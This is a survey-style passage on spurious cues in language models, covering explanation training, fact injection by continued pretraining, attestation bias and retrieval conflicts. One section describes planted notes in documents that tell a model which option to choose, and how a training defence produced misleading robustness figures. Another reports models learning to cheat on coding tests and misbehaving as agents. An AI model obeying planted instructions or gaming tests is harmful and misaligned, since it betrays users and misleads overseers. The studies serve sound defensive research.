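### Does the content of the explanation matter?

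Ludan and colleagues ran a version of the random-knowledge test on CREAK and e-SNLI, giving each training example an explanation written for a different example with the same label. On average, these mismatched explanations raised accuracy with a planted cue by 2.9 points over answer-only training, compared with 10.3 points for matching explanations. About a quarter of the gain therefore didn't require relevant content. This is stronger evidence that relevant knowledge helps than most of Fu and colleagues' results with random facts.

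The shuffled explanations still came from examples with the same label, so they kept any wording typical of that label. On CREAK, the average correlation between the cue and the model's answers was lower with shuffled explanations (0.12) than with the right ones (0.25). This doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied less on the cues, because the lower average includes a value of −0.43 for the cluster cue. A negative correlation means that the model's answers tended to go against the cue, so they still depended on it.

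Most datasets have no human explanations, so Ludan and colleagues had GPT-3 write them. They showed it ten examples with human explanations and a new example with its correct label, then added each explanation it wrote to the pool from which they drew examples for later prompts. On CREAK, these explanations improved accuracy by 8.3 points, compared with 10.0 for human ones. On e-SNLI, they improved it by 10.1 points, compared with 13.1.

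GPT-3 itself generated everything in this text except the ten human explanations and the labels, so most of the benefit didn't require new facts. Writing an explanation probably made the model use knowledge from its pretraining instead of relying on the cue. Human explanations might have a larger advantage on subjects that its pretraining didn't cover.

### A defence that taught a new shortcut

Any regularity in constructed data can itself become a cue. *Zuse* (Imam, 2026) gives an example. Imam's models read a document and choose from a fixed list of options, and someone could plant a note in the document telling the model which option to choose. To teach the models to ignore such notes, Imam added them to training documents and left the correct answers unchanged.

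In the first results, a model with 4 billion parameters chose the option named in the note in 0.2% of cases, down from 37.6%. But its accuracy was higher on documents with a planted note (81.7%) than on clean documents (75.6%), whereas a model that ignored the notes would have scored about the same on both.

Every planted note in the training data named a wrong option, so the model could learn to reject whichever option the note named. With four options, rejecting that one would raise the success rate of a random guess from 25% to 33%. The figure of 0.2% was also suspiciously low. Even without a note, a model sometimes picks a wrong option by mistake, and in a later run it picked the named option this way in 9.6% of cases.

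Imam then changed the training data so that some notes named the correct option. The model now chose the named option in 16.8% of cases, and its accuracy was 75.5% on clean documents and 71.9% on those with notes. These figures are more credible than the earlier, better-looking ones because the notes no longer reliably ruled out an answer. However, the comparison uses only one training run for each version of the data, and the second run also left out some reordered copies of the training examples. In the finished 27-billion-parameter model, planted notes lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 85.6%.

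The notes in Imam's test still always name a wrong option, so a model that kept some of its old habit of rejecting whatever it is told to choose would appear more robust than it is. Adding notes that name the correct option would expose this habit, because rejecting that option would give a wrong answer.

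## New facts added to large language models by further training

BERT scored 91.1% on the one-word challenge set without WordNet because pretraining had already stored many word relations in its weights. Developers also store new facts in a large language model's weights by training it further, for example on the contents of a company's manuals. In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in the new documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on questions and answers about them.

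Continued pretraining minimises

−Σₜ log p(*s*ₜ | *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁)

where *s*ₜ is token *t* of a document. Nothing in this formula separates a fact from its wording. The web states a well-known fact in thousands of ways, so no single phrasing predicts it. A manual may state a fact only once, and the model then reads the identical sentence in every pass through the data. The exact words before the answer predict it perfectly and can become a cue. This is a spurious correlation in which the next word takes the place of the label. It fails when a user asks about the fact in other words.

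### The same fact in other words

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, measured how strong this tie can be. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on invented countries and capitals. In the first stage, they trained one copy on 1,000 facts written only as statements ("The capital of A is B") and the other on the same facts in five forms, including "Capital of A: B" and a question with its answer. In the second stage, they trained both copies on the same 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. The table shows how often each copy completed a request with the right new capital after the second stage.

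| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The statement-only copy had stored the facts in its weights but couldn't produce them after a colon. Training it four times as long on the new facts left its score on the fourth request at zero. When Jang and colleagues replaced the copy's internal state just before the answer with the state that the ordinary statement produces, accuracy on the same request rose from 0% to 96.3%.

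The cue seems to be the last few words before the answer. In a version with five kinds of fact, ending the fourth request with "is" instead of a colon raised the statement-only copy's accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. Adding 30 unrelated tokens before a request did not change whether it worked.

The request on which the five-form copy scored 97.7% differs from one of its training forms only by a hyphen, which makes the score less impressive. On the last two requests in the table, which share no pair of adjacent tokens with any form from the first stage, it did little better than the other copy. The first stage also worked fairly well with false facts, because the model learned a way of answering and the truth of the examples mattered much less. After training on wrong capitals, a model averaged 68% on the third and fourth requests, compared with 1% after training on statements only.

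This experiment changes the wording and keeps the fact fixed, so it tests whether the model depends on an irrelevant cue, but only when it recalls facts.

Reciting a fact is also different from using it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues compared the two in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026). They taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models saw one statement repeatedly in two formats, while others saw 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences of the fact.

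One test question asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, a reply had to reach the right conclusion to pass, while under lenient grading it could also pass by only restating the fact. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones after training on repeated statements, compared with 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. Repeating the statement more often did not consistently improve scores on questions that required using the fact.

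The difference grew when O'Neill and colleagues added twenty facts one after another. At the end, models trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly, and models trained on varied examples answered 46%. In a further experiment, accuracy on earlier facts depended on how the later ones were taught. It was 44% to 48% if the later facts came with varied examples and 8% to 9% if they came as repeated statements, regardless of how the earlier facts had been taught. Narrow training on one fact can therefore stop a model from using others. It doesn't necessarily erase them, since statements of many facts that the model could no longer use remained much more probable than before training.

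### Facts that stay in one format

Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models*, studied changes in format that go beyond rephrasing. They found that GPT-4o filled gaps in some Wikipedia passages less accurately after they rewrote the passages as bedtime stories.

For a controlled test, they replaced facts with random sequences of 8 to 512 tokens, which no model could predict in advance. They made 32 sequences for Wikipedia text and 32 for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and inserted each one 8,192 times at random places in text of its format. They then gave the model a passage in one of the formats, followed by the first few tokens of a sequence, and measured the average log-probability it assigned to the remaining tokens.

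A model trained in the ordinary way was almost perfect when the passage matched the sequence's original format. With the other format, its average log-probability per token was −0.0048 for Wikipedia sequences and −0.0153 for story sequences. Even small values add up over a long sequence. At −0.0153 per token, the probability of completing 256 tokens correctly is exp(−0.0153 × 256), or about 2%. The table converts the other averages in the same way.

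| Training | Wikipedia sequence after a story | Story sequence after Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with as much time as CASCADE | 30% | 2% |
| Rewriting, one copy in the other format per four originals | 82% | 57% |
| Rewriting, equal numbers in both formats | 98% | 93% |
| CASCADE | 99.9% | 99.9% |

"Rewriting" means putting half of the sequences into the other format as well and testing the model on the remaining half. This helps even with sequences that the model never saw in the other format, but it requires thousands of copies of each rewritten sequence. With real facts, someone would have to find and rewrite them all.

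CASCADE instead changes how much surrounding text the model sees in training. If a window of text contains only the sequence, there is no format for the model to associate with it. The developer doesn't know where a sequence starts or how long it is, so CASCADE cuts the same data into windows of 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 1,024 tokens. Each window overlaps the next by half. A 100-token sequence completely fills at least one 64-token window, wherever it falls. The training loss is the average over the eight window lengths:

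(1/8) Σₘ₌₃¹⁰ *L*ₘ

Here *L*ₘ is the usual next-token loss on windows of 2ᵐ tokens, counted only over the second half of each window so that the model always has some context.

When generating text, the model makes a prediction from each length of context and gives more weight to the confident ones. Each prediction's weight is proportional to 1/(−*c*), where *c* is the log-probability of its most likely next token. Short contexts mattered most for the first few tokens. Training with this loss takes about eight times as long in practice, but ordinary training still performed worse when given the same amount of time.

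Zhou and Zhang's experiment is also a direct test of a cue, because they changed an irrelevant feature, the format, and measured its effect on recall. They did not try CASCADE on real data, where it may work less well. A short window can separate a random sequence from the story around it because the sequence has no style. But a real fact in a children's story is written in the language of children's stories, so no window length can separate the fact from that style.

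### Corrupting the input

CASCADE changes the window, while KItCAT changes the words inside it. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, reasoned that a model can't strengthen its reliance on an exact phrase if it never reads the same text twice. In each pass through the data, their method replaces a new random selection of the input tokens. The tokens that the model has to predict stay correct:

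−Σₜ log p(*s*ₜ | *s̃*₁ … *s̃*ₜ₋₁)

The symbol *s̃* marks the corrupted text. In their example, a sentence about Michael Chen, who leads product development as Chief Scientific Officer, reaches the model as "Michael ensures continues to lead product development like the irrigation Scientific Officer". The model must still predict "Chen" after "Michael" and "Chief" after "the". It can't rely on any single earlier word, because that word may be missing next time.

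There are four ways to choose the replacements. The two simplest are to use random tokens from the vocabulary or a special mask token. The third is to use plausible substitutes from a smaller language model, and the fourth is to mask only informative keywords.

The benchmarks consist of two IBM technical manuals, descriptions of 24 fictitious companies and a set of questions about lesser-known entities from Wikipedia. These collections are small, with about 85,000 tokens in the company descriptions and about 25,000 in the first manual. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the four benchmarks, as judged by another language model.

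| Training | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Standard continued pretraining | 17.6% | 17.8% | 13.9% |
| KItCAT, random tokens | 27.7% | 18.5% | 14.4% |
| KItCAT, mask tokens | 25.9% | 19.9% | 14.8% |
| KItCAT, masked keywords | 19.6% | 19.0% | 14.9% |
| KItCAT, plausible substitutes | 23.0% | 16.9% | 11.3% |

On Mistral, corruption with random tokens scored ten points higher than standard training. On the other two models, no version improved the score by more than about two points, and corruption with plausible substitutes did worse than no corruption. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the model, although Pulivarthi and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. Even with the best average score, more than 70% of the answers were wrong.

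KItCAT's main advantage is that it needs less computation. On the company descriptions, masking gave Mistral about the same accuracy as training on ten times as many paraphrases (27.6% and 27.4%), with 15% of the computation. Adding corruption to text generated by EntiGraph, which has a language model write about the links between entities in the documents, also raised accuracy from 36.1% to 53.1%. Corrupting 15% to 30% of the tokens worked best.

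Fu and colleagues similarly suggested that random facts helped because noise keeps a model from memorising its training examples. With KItCAT, the noise surrounds a true fact that the model must still predict, so it is easier to see why the noise would help the model learn that fact.

All of these results concern recall. Pulivarthi and colleagues say that KItCAT reduces reliance on spurious word patterns. As expected if standard training encourages such reliance, its error on held-out questions rose sharply after about seven passes, while KItCAT's stayed stable. But they did not ask for the same fact in several wordings, as Jang and colleagues did, or add an irrelevant cue to a question, so the better recall is consistent with their explanation but does not confirm it.

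### Seven prompts as a baseline

The more common remedy is to have a language model rewrite the documents many times. Some systems do this in several stages, and others train the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it when its text improves another model's answers. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, tested whether this complexity is worthwhile by comparing it with a fixed set of seven prompts. These ask for:

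- the key concepts
- a mind map
- implications
- searching questions with answers
- case studies
- a discussion between two readers
- an explanation in the style of a teacher

SPA generates equal amounts of text from each prompt and trains the model on all of it. In one test, Tang and colleagues expanded 200 Wikipedia passages from SQuAD to 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times their original length. After training on this text, Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about the passages without access to them.

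| Method | SQuAD accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 31.3% |
| SEAL (reinforcement learning) | 74.2% |
| Paraphrases only | 86.9% |
| Questions and answers only | 89.6% |
| Active Reading (two stages) | 90.3% |
| SPA | 91.3% |
| No further training, passage in the prompt | 91.4% |

With enough rewritten text, recall from the weights was almost as good as reading the passage. SEAL did best when there was little synthetic text but soon stopped improving, probably because its outputs had become repetitive. This fits other evidence that variety matters more than repetition.

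SPA also scored highest on questions about long documents, with 57.0% against EntiGraph's 56.2%, and on questions that combine several news articles. Its lead over the best rival is often only about one percentage point, so the better-supported conclusion is that elaborate methods offer little advantage over simple ones. At 22 million tokens, all seven prompts together scored 87.7%, and the best single prompt scored 85.5%.

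Training on plain questions and answers came within two points of SPA on SQuAD, where the test also consists of questions. Given Jang and colleagues' results, some of the benefit may come from practising the test format. Like Pulivarthi and colleagues, Tang and colleagues measured recall and did not test the effect of irrelevant cues.

### How firmly a model holds a new fact

A model may give the right answer but abandon it after a slight disturbance. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, measured this inside the network. They first used an existing technique, the Jacobian lens, to find the word that the model's later layers were most inclined to produce before it answered. This technique also gives a direction *v* in the model's internal space that makes the word more or less likely. They then pushed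 the internal state *h* along that direction in the last ten layers:

*h* + *α* (‖*h*‖ / ‖*v*‖) *v*

The fraction *α* sets the length of the push relative to the internal state *h*, so *α* = 0.07 means a push 7% as long as *h*. The researchers raised *α* in steps of 0.01, pushing in both directions, until the meaning of the answer changed. The smallest *α* that changed it is the causal robustness margin. Correct answers had larger margins on average than wrong ones in all three models and on all five sets of questions tested.

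One experiment tested how new knowledge affects the margin by fine-tuning the models on instructions and answers drawn from Wikipedia about certain entities, leaving out others as controls. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 11.1% to 55.4% on the trained entities and fell slightly on the controls. On the 427 questions about trained entities that Llama answered correctly only after the training, the average margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072. On those it still got wrong, the margin fell from 0.040 to 0.036.

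Part of the rise comes from selecting questions by their outcome, since correct answers tend to have larger margins. Among the controls, 32 answers also changed from wrong to right, and their margin rose from 0.032 to 0.042. The rise for the trained entities was about three times as large, which suggests that the added facts contributed.

Qwen2.5-7B's results are harder to attribute to the new facts. Its average margin rose by 0.018 for all trained entities and by 0.016 for the controls, about which it had learned nothing, so fine-tuning seems to have made its answers harder to shift in general. Gemma-3-12B's margin on newly correct answers rose from 0.011 to 0.020, while its margin on the controls barely changed.

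The margin measures how well an answer withstands a push inside the network, not a misleading word in the text. A model that has thoroughly learned a shortcut might also have a large margin. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the three models' wrong answers had average margins of 0.112 to 0.137. In each model, this was larger than the average for correct answers about the entities in PopQA, the source of the fine-tuning questions. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Komanduri and colleagues judged changes of answer differently on the two sets, but they show that a stable answer can still be wrong.

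### Explaining the rule before ambiguous examples

Further training can also supply a different kind of knowledge, namely which of two rules the examples are meant to teach. Lin and colleagues showed with coloured digits that examples alone may not make this clear. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested whether training on documents beforehand can make it clear.

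Researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages by one of two rules. One rule is to choose the cheapest crew. The other is a charter that ignores price and favours the qualified crews with the fewest voyages that year. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, was first trained on 190 million tokens of manuals, reports and other documents about clerks who follow one of the rules. It was then shown 8,192 demonstrations, in all of which both rules pick the same crew.

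The documents changed which rule the model generalised. When the two rules called for different crews, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This result bears more directly on irrelevant cues than the recall scores do, because it concerns the choice between a real rule and a shortcut that fits the examples equally well. The explanations may not account for the whole effect, because many of the documents also contained worked cases.

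The effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 demonstrations (2%) with ones that followed the opposite rule, the charter model's adherence fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's preference for the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. Switching rules reduces training error, because the opposite rule now fits every demonstration and the rule in the documents fits only 98%. In conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its rule would not have revealed the change.

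The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. In another experiment, the demonstrations followed the charter but left out two of its seven clauses. Training on the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's adherence to those two clauses from 19% to 53%. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters improved less, from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents contained descriptions instead of worked cases of these clauses. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

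Baines and colleagues also reproduced Model Spec Midtraining, an earlier method of the same kind. In one of its tests, documents explain a liking for cream cheese either by its low price or by its being American, and the model then trains on examples of liking cream cheese. If the documents change how the model interprets the examples, the two together should strengthen the corresponding value (*T*) by more than the sum of their separate effects:

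*T*(both) − *T*(examples only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither) > 0

Across six models and two explanations, this held clearly in six of the twelve cases and marginally in one.

The documents gave more protection in another test, which measured harmful actions by a model working as an agent. When 2% of the examples contradicted the intended behaviour, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 31% of cases if it had been trained on the documents and in 65% if it had not. With the documents and no contradictory examples, it misbehaved in 6% of cases.

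What a model already associates with a behaviour also affects how it responds to new documents. Jose and Stastny found in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) that documents could link cheating on coding tests to new ethical views, but that documents presenting such cheating as acceptable did not stop a model that learned to cheat from becoming misaligned more broadly. Later training can also weaken the effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports that training on stories about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems changed a model's answers to similar questions, but the differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests after the model had been trained to reason.

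## World knowledge as a source of error

A model can answer from facts stored in its weights instead of from the text it is reading. In NLI, a hypothesis can be true without following from the premise. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas", although the second sentence is true. A model that answers "entailment" because it recognises the hypothesis as a fact is using world knowledge as a shortcut.

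### True hypotheses with random premises

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, measured this tendency in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They call it attestation bias, because the training text attests to the hypothesis. They used 1,784 pairs from Levy/Holt, a dataset in which the premise and hypothesis of each pair name the same two entities but relate them differently. Half of the pairs are entailments.

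The researchers first asked each model whether each hypothesis on its own was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the premise in each pair with a random one about the same entities, for example changing "was the Governor of Texas" to "resided in Texas", but kept the hypothesis. A random premise rarely entails the hypothesis, so "entailment" was nearly always the wrong answer.

GPT-3.5 still answered that the random premise entailed the hypothesis for 41.3% of the pairs whose hypothesis it had labelled true, compared with 18.8% of the others. The mistake was therefore 2.2 times as likely when the model had labelled the hypothesis true. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. In a manual check, 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis by accident. These pairs could explain GPT-3.5's gap only if it had labelled nearly all of their hypotheses true. LLaMA and PaLM had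 only been pretrained, so fine-tuning can't have caused their gaps.

A second experiment changed the names but kept the labels. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same holds for any other country and food. The table shows the share of true entailments each model recognised.

| Names in the pair | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
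| Placeholders such as "location X" | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Random names, rare in the news | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Random names, common in the news | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

The names don't affect the inference, so a model that relied on the premise would score the same in every row. All three models did worst, or nearly worst, with common names in new combinations. A familiar name may trigger many stored facts, none of which matches the sentence.

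The bias causes the most errors when the truth of a hypothesis doesn't match whether the premise entails it. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube". Both statements are true, but the second does not entail the first, since a company can own something without having bought it. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where judging by the truth of the hypothesis gives the right label and 10.8 on pairs where it gives the wrong one. LLaMA fell from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM from 79.1 to 31.5.

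Placeholders narrowed these gaps but made the models rely more on another cue, the frequency of the wording. Specific terms are usually rarer than general ones and often entail them, as "sprint" entails "run". With placeholders and random premises, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the premise used rarer wording than the hypothesis.

### Training on statements that are false

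One remedy is to train models on valid inferences between false statements. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives these inferences from an entailment graph, a set of rules about which predicates imply which others. One rule is that a person who was assassinated in a place died there.

To build the graph, the researchers used a parser to extract statements from news articles in which several outlets described the same events. A program then scored pairs of predicates by how often they occurred with the same entities, on the assumption that such predicates describe the same event. The researchers filled the rules with random names of the right type. In one resulting pair, "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" entails "Steve Jobs died in London", although both statements are false. The model can't get the label for such pairs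 from memory, so it has to learn how the predicates are related.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 5,500 entailments and 5,500 non-entailments of this kind. They measured the bias with random premises, as

P("entailment" | hypothesis recognised) − P("entailment" | hypothesis not recognised)

The table gives this difference in percentage points. The last two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which measures how well each model separated the labels when common names replaced the originals. A perfect score is 100.

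| Model | Bias before | Bias with step-by-step prompt | Bias after training | AUC before | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 | 61.0 | 68.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 | 59.1 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 69.6 | 76.7 |

Training removed more than half of the bias in every model. A model could also lower this measure by answering "entailment" less often in general, so Cheng and colleagues compared the models at the same accuracy. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias too, but it lowered the AUC with common names by two to four points.

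This is one of the clearer cases of added knowledge displacing a shortcut, because the experimenters identified the cue and measured its effect before and after. The added knowledge was about what predicates mean, and it displaced a shortcut that relied on facts about entities. It is less certain how far the benefit extends, because the training pairs have the same simple form as Levy/Holt and the researchers tested only NLI. On SNLI, which rarely names entities, scores moved by less than one point in either direction.

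Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, took the opposite approach and used the bias. Their system has the model rewrite a premise as several similar statements that match facts it has learned, asks about each one, and combines the answers. For example, a question about two obscure companies could become one about Google and YouTube, for which the model's memorized answer is more likely to be the logically correct one. This method reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

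### Believable conclusions in newer models

People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call belief bias: they accept an invalid argument more readily when they believe its conclusion. An example is "everything with an engine needs oil, and cars need oil, so cars have engines". *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tests 14 models for this bias with 160 short arguments. The table shows accuracy when an argument's validity matches the believability of its conclusion and when the two conflict. The last row is calculated from the make-up of the test.

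| Model | Agree | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% |
| Always "invalid" | 78.0% | 25.6% |

The best models had almost no bias. Poddar and colleagues conclude that most of the others had a good deal, with an average gap of 10.8 points, but the last row is a reason to doubt this. Half of the arguments use invented words such as "blargs", and the researchers grouped these with the unbelievable arguments, so most arguments in the first column are invalid and most in the second are valid. A model that rejects nearly every argument will therefore appear biased, and Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments.

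The measure can be very misleading. The thinking version of Qwen3-Next had a gap of 28 points, but it almost never accepted an invalid argument. Its errors imply that it rejected about 62% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of the other valid ones, a small effect in the opposite direction to belief bias.

In 2026, SemEval, an annual set of competitions in language processing, included a task on the same problem. Entrants had to judge whether arguments were valid, and the organisers measured accuracy and the content effect, which is how much an argument's believability changed the answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on arguments with placeholders instead of real things. The model reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) had a program convert each argument to its logical form and look that form up in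 a list of the 24 valid ones, which earned a perfect score in English. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that stripping arguments to their structure greatly reduced the content effect without heavy fine-tuning.

These systems succeed by removing world knowledge altogether, which is possible because the validity of a syllogism depends only on its form. Form alone is not enough for other inferences, such as whether a woman selling bamboo sticks is taking money for them.

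### When relying on world knowledge is right

Using world knowledge is often correct, as the bamboo pair illustrates. Bowman and colleagues asked SNLI's writers to use what they knew about the world, and readers need default assumptions when a text leaves something out, as Schwartz and Stanovsky argue.

World knowledge is a sound basis for inference when it connects the premise to the hypothesis, but a source of error when it replaces the premise. "People who sell things take money" connects them, so if the woman in the premise gives the sticks away instead of selling them, the contradiction disappears. The fact that Bush was a Texan politician, however, makes the hypothesis true under any premise. The random-premise test can therefore distinguish a sound default from attestation bias, because it changes the premise and keeps the hypothesis.

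Ambiguity in the question doesn't explain much of GPT-3.5's bias. The question in Levy/Holt's format is whether, given the premise, it is true that the hypothesis holds. Since Bush *was* a politician from Texas, an honest reader might answer yes whatever the premise. But McKenna and colleagues gave the models four worked examples with explanations and offered entailment, neutral and contradiction as the possible answers. They also told GPT-3.5 that the statements were hypothetical and that it should ignore whether they were true. With random premises, it then answered "entailment" for 39.0% of the recognised hypotheses and 17.6% of the others, almost the same ratio as before.

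Poddar and colleagues raise a different worry, that the best models are becoming formal reasoners that have lost the human sense of what is plausible. They cite these models' score of only about 52% when judged on believability. However, the models had been asked about validity, and the researchers compared their answers with believability labels. A perfect judge of validity would match 82 of the 160 labels, or 51%, so the score doesn't measure how well a model would judge plausibility if asked to.

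Whether a default assumption is appropriate depends on the task. A reader of a story may assume that a character is pleased with a present until the text suggests otherwise. Logicians call such reasoning defeasible, and *DERELAB* (2026) is a benchmark for it. But if an employee asks what a company's rulebook says about notice periods and the rulebook doesn't cover them, the model should say so. Supplying the notice period that is usual elsewhere would mislead the employee.

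### Memory against retrieved text

The rulebook is a typical use of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up facts when it answers. A developer cuts the documents into passages and computes a vector for each. When a question arrives, a program computes its vector, finds the passages with the closest vectors and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Fetching more passages makes the program less likely to miss the relevant one, but it also brings in more irrelevant text.

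The retrieved text may contradict what the model has stored. In an early test, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another name, date or number and asked the original question. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) reports the results as a memorisation ratio,

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of questions for which the model gave the original answer and *p*ₛ the share for which it gave the substitute. If a model gives the original 30% of the time and the substitute 50%, the ratio is 37.5%.

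The models often kept the original answer, especially to questions like those in their training data. Relying on memory in this way can protect a model against corrupted documents. When the experimenters replaced a number with a piece of text, which made the passage obviously wrong, one model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data.

A year later, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that a model trained with many passages for each question relied on memory much less. Its ratio was below 3.6% on one set of questions and below 8.5% on another. The model relied on memory more when the passages were less likely to contain the answer. The earlier worked example would predict this, since the best rule for the training data uses whichever source is more reliable there.

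Recent models usually answer from the text they are given, even when it is false. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Many of the questions were obscure, and following the text is reasonable when a model lacks the answer. But even on the best-known third of the subjects, four of the five models followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time, and the fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, did so 72% of the time.

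The models followed the false sentence less often when they had first answered from memory and then received it as a "new source". Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. Famous facts were harder to overturn. For Claude, a tenfold increase in Wikipedia page views was associated with about 59% lower odds of following the false sentence. Part of this may be due to the false answers, which Jeripity Venkata drew at random and which may have looked less plausible for famous subjects.

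The prompt's wording had the largest effect. When the prompt asked for an answer based only on the document, the models nearly always followed it. When the prompt asked them to use their own knowledge, the rate ranged from 6% to 71%, depending on the model. A developer can therefore choose which source should take priority, but some models comply poorly.

These differences help reconcile two accounts of the problem. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) points to studies in which models often ignored the text provided, while Jeripity Venkata's models seldom did when they were given only one document. Either behaviour can be correct, because a document may correct a model's outdated knowledge or may itself be mistaken.

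*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) sorts remedies into those that make a model more faithful to the text and those that make it more faithful to its memory, and notes that neither kind adapts to individual cases. Changing the network directly has also proved unreliable. Some attention heads seem to favour memory and others the text, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that heads can switch roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly.

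### Irrelevant passages and the way they are written

A retrieved passage can make a model less accurate even if the passage is true. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true passages on unrelated subjects with each of 147 questions. The model answered none correctly and replied each time that it lacked the information, although it could answer many of the questions from memory. It was also about six points more accurate with no passages than with those an ordinary search had found. For instance, it could name Colin Kaepernick's football team without a search, but not after a search that missed the relevant text.

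The cause was the instruction to answer only from the passages, which the model followed completely. Canedo measured this effect, which isn't a shortcut, by giving the same kind of instruction without any facts. A better instruction, if the application allows it, would be to use the passages where they are relevant and mark anything else as coming from memory.

Instructions may not explain every case. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment on six models in which adding a passage made them abandon a correct answer more than 60% of the time, whether or not the passage was relevant. But *MUDDLE* (2026) notes that the harm depends on how the passage relates to the question, and that some off-topic documents have improved answers.

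Irrelevant passages are most dangerous when they resemble the question, because a similarity search is likely to retrieve them. Jia and Liang's misleading sentences resembled their questions in this way. Models also make less use of a relevant passage in the middle of a long prompt than of one near either end, according to *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025).

The style of a passage can also be a cue. Longpre and colleagues replaced one name in each passage, and their models kept the original answer about 47% of the time. In a 2024 experiment, Xie and colleagues used fluent text composed to support a false answer, and their models adopted it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the writing, because replacing one name leaves other details that still fit the old answer. If Longpre and colleagues' models followed the text in the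 remaining 53% of cases, the gap is 43 points. The experiments used different models three years apart, so fluency can't explain the whole gap.

A comparison within a single model is more convincing. Jeripity Venkata reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included highly plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. In controlled tests, confident wording also made models more likely to follow a passage, but in real documents it had almost no relation to whether they used the text.

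### Outdated facts and wrong senses

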